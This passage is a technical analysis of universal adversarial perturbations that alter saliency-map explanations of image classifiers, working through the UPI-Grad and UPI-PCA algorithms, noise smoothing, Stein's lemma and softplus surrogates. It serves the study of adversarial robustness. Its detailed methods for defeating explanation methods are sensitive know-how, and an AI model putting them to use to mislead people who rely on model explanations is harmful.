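Two images of two pixels each are enough to follow the algorithm by hand. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, a perturbation $(\delta_1,\delta_2)$ changes the map of image A by a squared distance of $4\delta_1^2$ and that of image B by $1.5(\delta_1+\delta_2)^2$. The average gradient is then $(5.5\delta_1+1.5\delta_2,\ 1.5\delta_1+1.5\delta_2)$. Take a Euclidean budget of 1 and a step size of 0.5, put both images in one minibatch, ignore the noise after the start, and let the starting point be $(0,\,0.2)$:

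| Step | $\delta$ before shrinking | $\delta$ after shrinking | Average squared map change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0, 0.20) | 0.03 |
| 1 | (0.15, 0.35) | (0.15, 0.35) | 0.23 |
| 2 | (0.83, 0.73) | (0.75, 0.66) | 2.62 |
| 3 | (3.31, 1.72) | (0.89, 0.46) | 2.94 |
| 4 | (3.67, 1.47) | (0.93, 0.37) | 2.99 |

The best possible perturbation is $(0.95,\,0.32)$, with an average of 3. The search reaches the edge of the budget in two steps. After that, the perturbation changes only in direction, turning towards pixel 1 because the two maps together are more sensitive to that pixel.

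There is no such assurance for a real network, because its objective can have many local peaks. Oskouie and Farnia acknowledge that a local search can get stuck, so they developed a second method, UPI-PCA. The choice of step may matter as well. UPI-Grad is very close to the algorithm of Shafahi and colleagues, who compared several types of step in an attack on labels. Their CIFAR-10 network was 95.2% accurate on unaltered images. Perturbations computed with plain gradient steps, the kind UPI-Grad uses, reduced its accuracy to 42.6%, while those computed with momentum, the Adam optimiser or the signs of the gradient all reduced it to between 13% and 14%. If the same holds for maps, UPI-Grad may underestimate how far a universal perturbation can move them. The first version of Oskouie and Farnia's paper, from November 2022, doesn't give the noise scale, the minibatch size or the number of passes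 through the data, so it is hard to judge how close the search came to its limit.

### The price of using one perturbation

However good the optimiser, the best per-image attacks set a ceiling on the average effect of a universal perturbation. Write $v_i(\delta)=\mathcal D\bigl(I(x_i),I(x_i+\delta)\bigr)$ for the effect on image $i$. For any $\delta$ within the budget, $v_i(\delta)$ is at most the largest effect possible on that image, so averaging over the images gives

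$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_i(\delta)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}v_i(\delta_i).$$

The proof also holds with noise if $v_i$ is the average effect over all draws. The two sides are equal only when a single perturbation is optimal for every image.

In the two-pixel example, the best perturbation for image A alone achieves 4 and the best for image B alone achieves 3, an average of 3.5. The universal perturbation achieves 3.6 on A and 2.4 on B, an average of 3, so it loses only a seventh of the possible effect. If the change to B's map were instead $3\delta_2^2$, which depends only on pixel 2, the best universal perturbation would put the whole budget on pixel 1. The average would fall to 2, and B's map wouldn't change.

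An attacker can always take the best perturbation for the most vulnerable image and apply it to every image, which guarantees an average effect of at least $1/n$ of the effect on that image. This lower limit is of little use, because for 10,000 images it is only 0.01% of that effect. Whether a universal perturbation comes near the upper limit therefore depends on how much the images share their sensitive directions.

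The inequality also helps check experiments. It holds for both training and new images, provided the per-image attacker can see them. If a UPI scores higher than a per-image attack with the same budget, the per-image search either failed to find better perturbations or had an extra restriction, such as a fixed label.

Attacks on labels have needed considerably larger pixel changes when they use one perturbation for all images. Shafahi and colleagues note that earlier universal attacks on ImageNet changed pixels by up to 10 brightness levels out of 255, while per-image attacks often did considerable damage with 2.

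### The missing condition on labels

Unlike the per-image attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, the UPI objective doesn't require the label to stay the same. Step 3 of UPI-Grad treats the predicted class as fixed while computing the gradient, so the search doesn't optimize for label changes, but the algorithm has no step to undo them when they occur.

Keeping labels unchanged is harder with a universal perturbation than with a per-image one. Ghorbani and colleagues can discard any step that changes the label of their one image. A single universal $\delta$ would have to preserve the labels of all $n$ images, and one image close to the border between two classes could rule out a perturbation that works well on all the others. Limiting the share of labels that may change would be more practical, as would penalizing changes in the network's outputs, which Dombrowski and colleagues did for single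 images.

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026), which attacks the explanations of models that connect images with text, describes the research area as manipulating explanations without altering predictions. The UPI objective covers a wider class of attacks than that description does. Later work on universal perturbations also includes attacks with the opposite aim of changing labels while keeping the maps stable, as in *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* by Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024).

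An attacker who can edit the network as well as the images can guarantee that no label changes. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added one constant pattern $m$ to every image and altered the network to cancel it. Each unit in the first layer computes $w^\top x+b$, and replacing $b$ with $b-w^\top m$ makes its output for $x+m$ equal to its original output for $x$. Later layers then receive the same inputs as before, so the edited network $f_2$ satisfies $f_2(x+m)=f_1(x)$ for every image $x$, where $f_1$ is the original network.

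The simple gradient doesn't change under this operation, but integrated gradients can. Kindermans and colleagues tested a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits. When they lowered every pixel's brightness by 1, the integrated gradients maps stayed the same if the reference image was black on the new scale, but changed if it was all zeros, which had meant black before the shift and now meant white. When they shifted the images by a pattern based on a hand-drawn cat instead, both kinds of reference failed, and the maps for a digit showed a cat.

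Substituting $f_2(y)=f_1(y-m)$ into the formula for integrated gradients shows that the new network's map for $x+m$, with reference $x^0$, equals the original network's map for $x$ with reference $x^0-m$. Adding the cat to the images therefore has the same effect as subtracting it from the reference. The simple gradient is unaffected because it has no reference. A UPI changes neither the network nor the reference, so it has to move each image to a point where the network's gradients are different.

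### Budgets in grey levels

Oskouie and Farnia tested their perturbations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 100,000 images in 200 categories. They set $\varepsilon$ to 1000/256 (3.91) for Tiny-ImageNet and 100/256 (0.39) for the other two, but don't give the norm or the brightness scale with these figures.

The budgets are most plausibly Euclidean norms, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A maximum norm of 3.91 would not restrict the perturbation on that scale, because a change of 1 already turns black into white. On a scale from 0 to 255, a maximum norm of 0.39 would be less than one brightness level. The shrinking in step 5 is also the exact projection for the Euclidean norm. Oskouie and Farnia explain that they chose smaller budgets for CIFAR-10 and MNIST because those images have a lower resolution, which affects the Euclidean norm but not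 the maximum norm.

On this reading, the root-mean-square change per entry is $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$. Multiplying by 255 gives the change in grey levels:

| Dataset | Image size | Entries ($d$) | Budget ($\varepsilon$) | Change per entry, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 3.91 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.39 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.39 | 3.6 |

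These figures assume that the networks received the images at their original size and brightness scale. Enlarging Tiny-ImageNet images to 224 by 224 pixels, for example, would reduce the figure of 9.0 to 2.6. Many image classifiers also divide the brightness values by their standard deviation, typically about a quarter of the full range. If Oskouie and Farnia added the perturbation after that step, the real changes would be about a quarter of those in the table.

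Oskouie and Farnia's Euclidean budget for CIFAR-10 was a tenth of their budget for Tiny-ImageNet. Resolution explains only part of this difference. A CIFAR-10 image has a quarter as many entries as a Tiny-ImageNet image, so half the budget would give the same change per entry. With a tenth of the budget, each entry changes by only a fifth as much, so a weaker effect on CIFAR-10 needn't mean that the explanations are more stable there.

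The Tiny-ImageNet perturbation is about as strong on average as those of Ghorbani and colleagues, who allowed changes of at most 8 levels per pixel. But a Euclidean limit allows some entries to change much more than others, and 3.91 is enough to turn 15 entries from black to white. The CIFAR-10 perturbations are much weaker than the classification UAPs of Shafahi and colleagues, whose limit of 8 levels per entry allows a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, more than four times the UPI limit. The cat pattern was far stronger still, with changes of up to 0.3, or 76 levels. Kindermans and colleagues set that limit only to keep the digit visible.

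Within each dataset, Oskouie and Farnia scaled all the perturbations to the same norm, including the random ones and the classification UAPs, which they computed with Shafahi and colleagues' method. UPI-Grad does not keep the perturbed image's brightness between black and white. If the system that receives the images cuts off values outside that range, it removes part of the perturbation, and how much depends on the image. On the black background of an MNIST digit, every entry that darkens the image would have no effect.

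## Why does the gradient vanish, and what does added noise do?

UPI-Grad follows the gradient of the distance between maps, so it cannot make progress where that gradient is zero. The gradient can be zero for two unrelated reasons. First, at $\delta=0$ the two maps are identical, so the distance is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero for any network. Second, in a ReLU network the simple gradient is constant across regions of image space, so the gradient of the distance is zero at almost every $\delta$. Oskouie and Farnia add noise to deal with the first problem and don't discuss the second.

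### Starting at the minimum

A small perturbation of one image changes a smooth map by about $J\delta$, so the squared distance is approximately

$$\|J\delta\|_2^2=\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta ,\qquad\text{with gradient}\qquad 2J^\top J\,\delta .$$

This function has its minimum at $\delta=0$, where its gradient is zero, so a gradient search that starts exactly there never moves. The function is also symmetric, since $\delta$ and $-\delta$ change the map equally, so there is no basis at the minimum for choosing one direction over its opposite. Oskouie and Farnia describe this symmetry as a significant challenge for universal attacks.

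Averaging over Gaussian noise $Z$ gives

$$\mathbb E_Z\|J(\delta+Z)\|_2^2=\|J\delta\|_2^2+\sigma^2\,\mathrm{trace}(J^\top J).$$

The term that mixes $\delta$ and $Z$ drops out because $Z$ has mean zero. The trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, doesn't depend on $\delta$. The noise therefore raises the bowl by a constant without changing its shape, so the gradient at zero is still zero. With many images, the average of their matrices $J^\top J$ replaces the single matrix, and the result is the same.

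Real maps also have higher-order terms, which can tilt the averaged objective slightly. If the squared distance in one dimension is $\delta^2+\delta^3$, its averaged slope at zero is $3\sigma^2$, or 0.0003 for $\sigma=0.01$. A single noise draw $z$ gives a slope of about $2z$, typically 0.02 in size, so individual draws move the search much more than their average does.

UPI-Grad gets such pushes from its random starting $\delta$ and from the new noise it draws at every step. Suppose $J^\top J=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, so the squared distance is $4\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2$. With a step size of 0.1 and no further noise, each step multiplies $\delta_1$ by 1.8 and $\delta_2$ by 1.2. Five steps move $\delta$ from $(0.01, 0.01)$ to about $(0.189, 0.025)$, so the perturbation is now mostly on the more sensitive pixel.

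Because the growth is exponential, starting from a tiny vector adds few steps. The vector reaches a length of 1 in 8 steps from $(0.01,0.01)$ and in 24 steps from $(10^{-6},10^{-6})$.

New noise at each step changes the updates to $1.8\,\delta_1+0.8\,z_1$ and $1.2\,\delta_2+0.2\,z_2$. The table gives the standard deviation of each entry after five steps, before the search reaches its budget:

| Start | Noise during the steps | $\delta_1$ | $\delta_2$ |
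|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | $18.9\sigma$ | $2.5\sigma$ |
| Zero | One new draw per step | $10.1\sigma$ | $0.7\sigma$ |
| Random | One new draw per step, as in UPI-Grad | $21.4\sigma$ | $2.6\sigma$ |
| Zero | Exact average over all draws | 0 | 0 |

Either source of randomness is enough. The last row shows what would happen if the search started from zero and used the exact averaged gradient. Averaging 100 draws at each step would estimate the stated objective more accurately but make the first push from zero ten times weaker.

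Oskouie and Farnia also intend the noise to "smoothen" the objective. For a smooth map, however, the average over the noise still has zero gradient at the same point, to this order. The search leaves that point only because UPI-Grad never computes the average exactly.

Ghorbani and colleagues start their per-image search at the unaltered image and add no noise. Their top-$k$ and targeted attacks can start there because they change a sum of map entries, which need not be at its minimum on the original image. The mass-centre attack instead maximises an unsquared distance, whose slope doesn't shrink as the distance approaches zero. At exactly zero, where the search starts, the gradient formula gives 0/0, and the published algorithm has no rule for that first step. After any small change to the image, the attack takes full-sized steps because it uses only the signs of the gradient.

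### Maps that change in jumps

None of this helps if the map doesn't respond to small changes. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions with flat sides, and its score is linear inside each one. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the matrix of second derivatives is therefore zero almost everywhere. All images in one region have the same simple gradient, so the map changes only when the image crosses into another region.

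In the two-pixel classifier, the point $(0.51, 1)$ is just on the bright side of the corner at $x_1=0.5$. Darkening pixel 1 by less than 0.01 doesn't change the map, but just past that point the squared distance jumps from 0 to 1.47. The objective is flat on both sides of the jump, so UPI-Grad would be just as stuck starting from a random point as from zero.

Averaging over noise turns the jump into a slope. With $\sigma=0.02$, the noise moves the image across the boundary 31% of the time when $\delta=0$, which gives an average squared distance of 0.45. That average rises at a rate of 26 as pixel 1 darkens. Here the averaged objective has a nonzero gradient at $\delta=0$, because the map changes too abruptly for the bowl-shaped approximation to apply. Across a dataset, the slopes partly cancel because some images have a boundary on the darker side and others on the brighter side.

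Yet UPI-Grad's usual method cannot detect this slope. It estimates the gradient of the average by drawing noise and differentiating the distance at the resulting point. In this example every such derivative is zero, so drawing more noise samples does not help.

The same difficulty affects robot control, where contact between objects can make a simulated outcome jump. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reduce it to a single step function, $u(t)=1$ for $t\ge 0$ and $u(t)=0$ otherwise. Its average under Gaussian noise, $\mathbb E[u(t+Z)]$, is a smooth S-shaped curve whose slope at the jump is

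$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx\frac{0.399}{\sigma}.$$

For $\sigma=0.1$ the slope is 3.99, but the sampled derivatives are all zero. Their spread is therefore also zero and does not reveal the error.

### Stein's lemma and the missing term

A different calculation recovers the slope. The average $\mathbb E[f(x+Z)]$ weights the values of $f$ by a Gaussian bell curve centred at $x$. Moving $x$ shifts the bell curve and leaves $f$ where it is, so it is enough to differentiate the bell curve:

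$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E[f(x+Z)]=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\bigl[f(x+Z)\,Z\bigr].$$

This formula needs only the values of $f$. It holds even if $f$ has jumps, provided that $f$ doesn't grow too fast.

Stein's lemma connects the right-hand side to the derivatives of $f$. In the version that Oskouie and Farnia use in their appendix, it states that

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\bigl[f(x+Z)\,Z\bigr]=\mathbb E\bigl[\nabla f(x+Z)\bigr]$$

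for every Lipschitz function, meaning one whose change is at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Together the two formulas show that the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients. UPI-Grad relies on this exchange whenever it differentiates at a sampled point.

The proof of the lemma integrates by parts, and each jump in $f$ leaves an extra term. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) derives that term for a function of one variable. If $f$ jumps at the points $t_1,\dots,t_m$, then

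$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\mathbb E\bigl[f(x+Z)Z\bigr]=\mathbb E\bigl[f'(x+Z)\bigr]+\frac1\sigma\sum_{k=1}^m\phi\!\left(\frac{t_k-x}{\sigma}\right)\bigl[f(t_k^+)-f(t_k^-)\bigr],$$

where $\phi$ is the standard bell curve, with a peak of 0.399, and the square bracket is the height of the jump. For the step function the first term is zero, and the second gives the whole slope of $0.399/\sigma$. For a function without jumps, only the first term remains.

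The smoothness bound behind Oskouie and Farnia's spectral method requires the map distance to be Lipschitz in $\delta$. The simple gradient of a ReLU network does not meet this condition, because the distance jumps at the boundaries between the network's linear regions.

Torop and colleagues apply the same idea to second derivatives. Averaging the second derivatives of a ReLU network over noise gives zero, but multiplying its sampled gradients by the noise gives the right answer:

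$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\bigl[Z\,\nabla S(x+Z)^\top\bigr]=\nabla_x^2\,\mathbb E\bigl[S(x+Z)\bigr].$$

The result is the Hessian of the noise-averaged score, called SmoothHess. Computing it requires only ordinary gradients, and an attacker could use it to estimate how the simple gradient of the averaged score responds to a perturbation.

### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Ghorbani and colleagues avoid the problem by searching on a softplus copy of the network. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) does the same for attacks that alter the network's weights, using softplus during the search and switching back to ReLU for the evaluation. It also lists GELU and SiLU, two other smooth functions, as possible substitutes.

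The softplus function is

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\ln\bigl(1+e^{\beta z}\bigr).$$

ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the corner. Softplus spreads this change over a width of roughly $1/\beta$, and its second derivative, as Dombrowski and colleagues note, never exceeds $\beta/4$. The choice of $\beta$ is a compromise between matching ReLU closely and giving the search a usable signal away from the corner:

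| $\beta$ | Difference from ReLU at the corner | Second derivative at the corner | Second derivative 0.1 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.069 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 250 | about $4\times10^{-41}$ |

In ordinary single-precision arithmetic, the last entry usually rounds to zero, so the original problem returns when $\beta$ is very large. With a small $\beta$, the search has a clear direction, but it uses the maps of a network that differs noticeably from the ReLU network. The attacker has to test the finished perturbation on the ReLU network to see whether it still works.

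Noise doesn't fully solve the problem of a large $\beta$. If a smooth step, $1/(1+e^{-\beta t})$, replaces the step function, with $\beta=1{,}000$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the function is continuous, so Stein's lemma applies and the sampled derivatives are correct on average. But 99% of the slope lies within 0.005 of the centre, where only about 4% of draws land, and 44% of batches of 20 draws have none there. Suh and colleagues use the term "empirical bias" for this situation, in which the estimate is correct on average but a typical small sample is far off and looks precise. A large network has many corners, so some are likely to be near any given image, which should make the problem less severe than with a single step.

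Softplus and added noise are closely related for a single unit. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats softplus as an approximation to ReLU averaged over Gaussian noise. For a one-layer network, Dombrowski and colleagues match softplus with parameter $\beta$ to noise with a width of about $1.74/\beta$.

The correspondence no longer holds in deeper networks, because softplus smooths every unit inside the network while input noise smooths only the final output. Torop and colleagues tested both on a six-layer ReLU network trained on a function of two inputs. The function's mixed second derivative was 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants around the origin, an average of 2.5. SmoothHess, which uses input noise, gave about 2.5 at the origin for all but the smallest amounts of noise. The softplus version reached that value only briefly as $\beta$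 varied, somewhere between 100 and about 3,200, evidently because its smoothing weighted the quadrants unequally.

### Using map values alone

An attacker can also keep the ReLU network and use the formula that needs no derivatives of the distance. For one image, each draw $z$ gives the estimate

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Bigl[\mathcal D\bigl(I(x),I(x+\delta+z)\bigr)-\mathcal D\bigl(I(x),I(x+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr]\,z .$$

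Subtracting the noise-free distance doesn't change the average, since $z$ has mean zero, but it reduces the scatter. Suh and colleagues use the same correction in their simulations. They prove that estimators of this kind are correct on average even when the function jumps, whereas estimators based on derivatives need the function to be continuous.

This estimate has a lot of random error. In the two-pixel example at $\delta=0$, a draw that darkens pixel 1 by 0.03 gives an estimate of −110 for that pixel's slope, and a draw that brightens it by 0.03 gives 0. The correct value is −26. The error also grows with the number of pixels. For a linear function of $d$ variables, the typical error after $N$ draws is $\sqrt{(d+1)/N}$ times the length of the true gradient. A Tiny-ImageNet picture has 12,288 entries, so the error is still as large as the gradient after about 12,300 draws, and reducing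 it to 10% of the gradient takes about 1.2 million. Sampled derivatives would give the gradient of a linear function exactly from a single draw. Searches over only a few numbers, such as Williams and colleagues' search over coloured circles, avoid most of this error.

Mixing the two estimates by giving more weight to the one with less scatter fails for the step function, because the sampled derivatives are always zero and so would receive all the weight. Suh and colleagues therefore limit the weight on the derivatives when the two estimates disagree too much. According to *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026), that rule needs separate tuning for each task because the estimates from function values are so noisy.

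Their alternative compares the spread of the sampled derivatives with the spread of the function's values. If the values differ widely but the derivatives are nearly identical, this suggests a jump, and the method then uses only the function values. At the step, the values are 0 and 1 equally often while every derivative is zero, so the test would detect the jump.

On standard robotics tasks, though, Onoda and colleagues obtained strong results by controlling the scatter without testing for jumps. This probably doesn't carry over to the simple gradient of a ReLU network. Robot simulations have long smooth stretches where derivatives are informative, but the simple gradient has no informative derivatives anywhere.

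### What the published results imply

Oskouie and Farnia don't say whether they used softplus, and their algorithm, UPI-Grad, has no step that estimates gradients from map values. If they had applied the algorithm as written to the simple gradient of raw ReLU scores, every update would have been zero. UPI-Grad would then have returned its random starting noise, which would have scored the same as a random perturbation. On most of their networks, UPI-Grad clearly outperformed random perturbations, so some part of the calculation must have supplied nonzero derivatives.

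Softplus is the obvious candidate, since they compare their method with Ghorbani and colleagues' attack. Another possibility is that they computed the maps from class probabilities rather than raw scores. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, is curved, and Torop and colleagues note that probabilities therefore have second derivatives even in a ReLU network. Within one region, the gradient of the winning class's probability $p_c$ is

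$$\nabla p_c=p_c\sum_{k\ne c}p_k\,(\nabla S_c-\nabla S_k).$$

The gradients on the right are constant there, but the probabilities vary from image to image and change the mixture. With two classes, there is only one other class, so normalisation cancels the variation and the map is constant again. With 10 or 200 classes, the normalised map can change smoothly, but a search based on these derivatives still misses the jumps at region boundaries.

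Integrated gradients behave differently because the formula multiplies the averaged slopes by the distance from the reference image. Differentiating that product gives a nonzero result even in a ReLU network, but the result can be badly wrong. At $(0.51,1)$ in the two-pixel classifier, with a black reference, pixel 1's exact unnormalised attribution is 3 and stays at 3 as the pixel brightens, so the correct derivative is 0. Differentiating a 100-point approximation gives 5.88, because the calculation includes the growing distance from the reference but omits the growing share of the line on which the slope is zero. UPI-Grad would move in this case, but the error would partly determine the direction.

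### How much noise

Oskouie and Farnia chose $\sigma$ to be much smaller than $\varepsilon$, but these numbers measure different things. The budget limits the length of the whole perturbation, while $\sigma$ is the typical change to one entry. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, a fact that Torop and colleagues use to set the radius of their smoothing. If $\varepsilon$ is a Euclidean budget and $\sigma$ is 1% of it, the noise has the following length:

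| Dataset | Entries ($d$) | Noise length as a share of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 111% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, enlarged to 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 388% |

The last row is a realistic case. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, for example, Zhang and Zhu (2019) enlarged Tiny-ImageNet pictures to that size before training. In both Tiny-ImageNet rows, the random start would already exceed the budget, and UPI-Grad would have to shrink it after the first step. The zero gradient at $\delta=0$ would then hardly matter, because the search would start far from zero.

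Even long noise may change the map only a little, because it spreads evenly over all directions. Its average squared effect is $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{trace}(J^\top J)$, compared with at most $\varepsilon^2\lambda$ for a perturbation within the budget, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $J^\top J$. If $\sigma$ is again 1% of $\varepsilon$ and the map is sensitive to a single direction, the noise has only 0.01% of the perturbation's maximum squared effect. If a Tiny-ImageNet map is instead equally sensitive to all 12,288 directions, the noise has 1.23 times that maximum, and most of the map change the search measures comes from noise.

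When the map has jumps, too little noise can leave the averaged slope close to zero. For the two-pixel classifier at $\delta=0$, the averaged slope is 26 with $\sigma=0.02$ but only 0.001 with $\sigma=0.002$, because the boundary is then five standard deviations away. Too much noise also reduces the slope, to 2.9 with $\sigma=0.2$, because it spreads the jump over a wide range. A useful $\sigma$ therefore depends on how far typical images lie from the nearest important boundary, and the budget doesn't determine that distance.

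### The difference from SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, a widely used explanation method, also adds Gaussian noise to the image, but it averages the explanation itself:

$$I_{\mathrm{Smooth}}(x)=\mathbb E_Z\bigl[\nabla_x S_c(x+Z)\bigr].$$

In practice, the user averages the gradients for a number of noisy copies of the picture. Zhang and Zhu used 100 copies and a noise scale of 10% of the brightness range. At Tiny-ImageNet's original resolution, this noise is nearly three times the length the UPI budget allows.

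In the UPI objective, the noise is part of the attacker's search. Oskouie and Farnia compare each noisy map with the original and average the squared distances afterwards. Their evaluation then uses ordinary maps of $x$ and $x+\delta$ with no noise. The order of averaging matters, because

$$\mathbb E_Z\|I(x+\delta+Z)-I(x)\|_2^2=\bigl\|\mathbb E_Z[I(x+\delta+Z)]-I(x)\bigr\|_2^2+V,$$

where $V$ is the total variance of the noisy map's entries. The attacker's objective therefore rewards a perturbation that moves images to places where noise scatters the map widely, even if the average map barely moves. SmoothGrad averages out that scatter.

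The noise scale $\sigma$ also has a different meaning in SmoothGrad, where increasing it changes the explanation the user sees. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove that more smoothing makes maps depend less on the particular training images, and that the smoothed map's distance from the simple gradient has an upper limit proportional to $\sigma\sqrt d$. In their experiments, more smoothing made maps more consistent between networks but less faithful to the original gradient. They state that this consistency doesn't imply resistance to adversarial perturbations, although *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) gives a separate guarantee for SmoothGrad as a defence.

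An attacker who targets SmoothGrad on a ReLU network faces the zero-derivative problem again. The exact average of the gradient over all noise is smooth, and before normalisation its Jacobian is the SmoothHess matrix. But the explanation shown to the user averages the gradients at perhaps 100 noisy copies of the image, and each of those gradients is piecewise constant. The derivative of that average is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker still needs softplus or one of the estimators based on Stein's lemma.

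## How does the spectral method find a shared direction?

Because UPI-Grad can get stuck at a local peak, Oskouie and Farnia developed UPI-PCA, which looks only for the best direction and sets the length afterwards. PCA stands for principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction that a set of vectors has most in common. The method is called spectral because it uses the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are known as the matrix's spectrum.

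### A separate multiplier for each image

The reformulated problem keeps one vector $\delta$ for the whole dataset but lets each image $x_i$ receive its own multiple of it, $c_i\delta$. Write $F_i(v)$ for the distance, averaged over the noise, between the original map of image $i$ and its map after the image moves by $v$. The problem is then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{c_i}\Bigl\{F_i(c_i\delta)-\frac{\lambda}{2}c_i^2\Bigr\}.$$

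A multiplier can be negative, so two images whose maps change fastest in opposite directions can still share a $\delta$. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, penalises large multipliers. Without it, the budget on $\delta$ would not limit the change to an image, because the image could receive a very large multiple of $\delta$. The budget is still needed because a longer $\delta$ can produce the same change with a smaller multiplier, which reduces the penalty.

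Let $g_i$ be the gradient of $F_i$ at $v=0$. The slope along the shared direction is then $a_i=g_i^\top\delta$. If $F_i$ were linear in that direction, the gain for image $i$ would be $c_ia_i-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}c_i^2$. This is largest at $c_i=a_i/\lambda$, where it equals $a_i^2/(2\lambda)$. A slope of −2 therefore gives the same gain as a slope of 2, since $c_i$ can be negative.

Proposition 1 limits the error from treating $F_i$ as a straight line. It assumes that the map distance is Lipschitz, with $L$ as its largest rate of change. It also requires $\lambda$ to exceed $\tau=L\sqrt d\,\varepsilon^2/\sigma$. The corrected result is

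$$\frac{a_i^2}{2(\lambda+\tau)}\ \le\ \max_{c_i}\Bigl\{F_i(c_i\delta)-\frac{\lambda}{2}c_i^2\Bigr\}-F_i(0)\ \le\ \frac{a_i^2}{2(\lambda-\tau)} .$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Stein's lemma turns the gradient of $F_i$ into an average of the distance multiplied by $Z/\sigma^2$. The Lipschitz assumption then limits how fast this gradient can change, to a rate of at most $K=L\sqrt d/\sigma$.
2. A function whose gradient changes no faster than $K$ stays within $\tfrac K2\|v\|_2^2$ of its tangent. Along $\delta$, this puts $F_i(c_i\delta)-F_i(0)$ between $c_ia_i-\tfrac\tau2c_i^2$ and $c_ia_i+\tfrac\tau2c_i^2$.
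3. Subtracting the penalty leaves two parabolas, which both have a highest point if $\lambda>\tau$. Those highest points are the two limits.

Oskouie and Farnia omit a factor of 1/2 from the limits, which is needed because the peak of $ca-\tfrac k2c^2$ is $a^2/(2k)$. Without it, their upper limit still holds but is looser than necessary, and their lower limit can fail. If $F_i$ is a straight line over the relevant range, the gain is $a_i^2/(2\lambda)$, which is less than the printed lower limit of $a_i^2/(\lambda+\tau)$ whenever $\tau<\lambda$. The omission doesn't affect the chosen direction, because halving every image's gain doesn't change the best $\delta$.

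Proposition 1 suggests replacing the original problem with the simpler one of maximising the average of $a_i^2$. The direction that solves it achieves at least $(\lambda-\tau)/(\lambda+\tau)$ of the best possible gain in the reformulated problem. This lower bound is a third when $\lambda=2\tau$ and 90% when $\lambda=19\tau$.

### A tighter constant, and its limits

The proof's first step is wasteful. It bounds the length of an average vector by the average length of the noise, which is close to $\sigma\sqrt d$. (The printed proof gives this average length as $\sigma\sqrt{2d/\pi}$, which is correct only for $d=1$, but the limit of $\sigma\sqrt d$ that follows is valid.) To find the length of a vector, it is enough to measure it along its own direction $u$. The noise along any one direction is a single Gaussian number with average absolute value $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so

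$$K=\frac{L}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\approx\frac{0.80\,L}{\sigma}.$$

The new constant does not depend on the number of pixels. For Tiny-ImageNet, with $d=12{,}288$, it is about 139 times smaller than the printed one, and $\tau$ shrinks by the same factor.

Even so, the guarantee covers only very short perturbations. At the best multiplier, the slope of $F_i$ along $\delta$ balances the slope of the penalty, so $\lambda|c_i|$ is at most $L\varepsilon$. Combined with $\lambda>\tau$, this limits the length of $c_i\delta$ to $\sigma/\sqrt d$ with the printed constant and to $1.25\sigma$ with the tighter one. If $\sigma$ is 1% of the budget $\varepsilon$, the second limit is 1.25% of the budget, and the finished attack, which uses the whole budget, is 80 times as long. Proposition 1 does not guarantee that the same direction is still good at that length.

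The simple gradient of a ReLU network also violates the Lipschitz assumption, because it has jumps. Replacing ReLU with softplus removes these jumps, but the map still jumps wherever the predicted class changes, because it then shows the gradient of a different score. Where the gradient is almost zero, a tiny change to the image can also change the normalised map completely.

A version of Proposition 1 still holds for ReLU maps, because the squared distance between two normalised maps never exceeds 4. Averaging any function with values between 0 and 4 over the noise gives a smooth function whose second derivative in any direction is at most $1.94/\sigma^2$. The proposition therefore holds with $\tau=1.94\,\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$, provided that $g_i$ is the gradient of the average. For the simple gradient of raw ReLU scores, that gradient can't be obtained from sampled derivatives.

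### Singular vectors and power iteration

The remaining task is to find the $\delta$ that maximises the average of $(g_i^\top\delta)^2$. The gradients form the rows of a matrix $G$, with one row per image and one column per pixel. The entries of $G\delta$ are the slopes, so the sum of their squares is the squared length of $G\delta$. The vector of length 1 that $G$ stretches most is the top right singular vector of $G$, and the top singular value is the factor by which $G$ stretches it.

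Proposition 2 states that this vector gives the best direction when the budget limits the Euclidean norm. The proof rewrites the objective as

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(g_i^\top\delta)^2=\delta^\top M\delta,\qquad M=\frac1n\,G^\top G .$$

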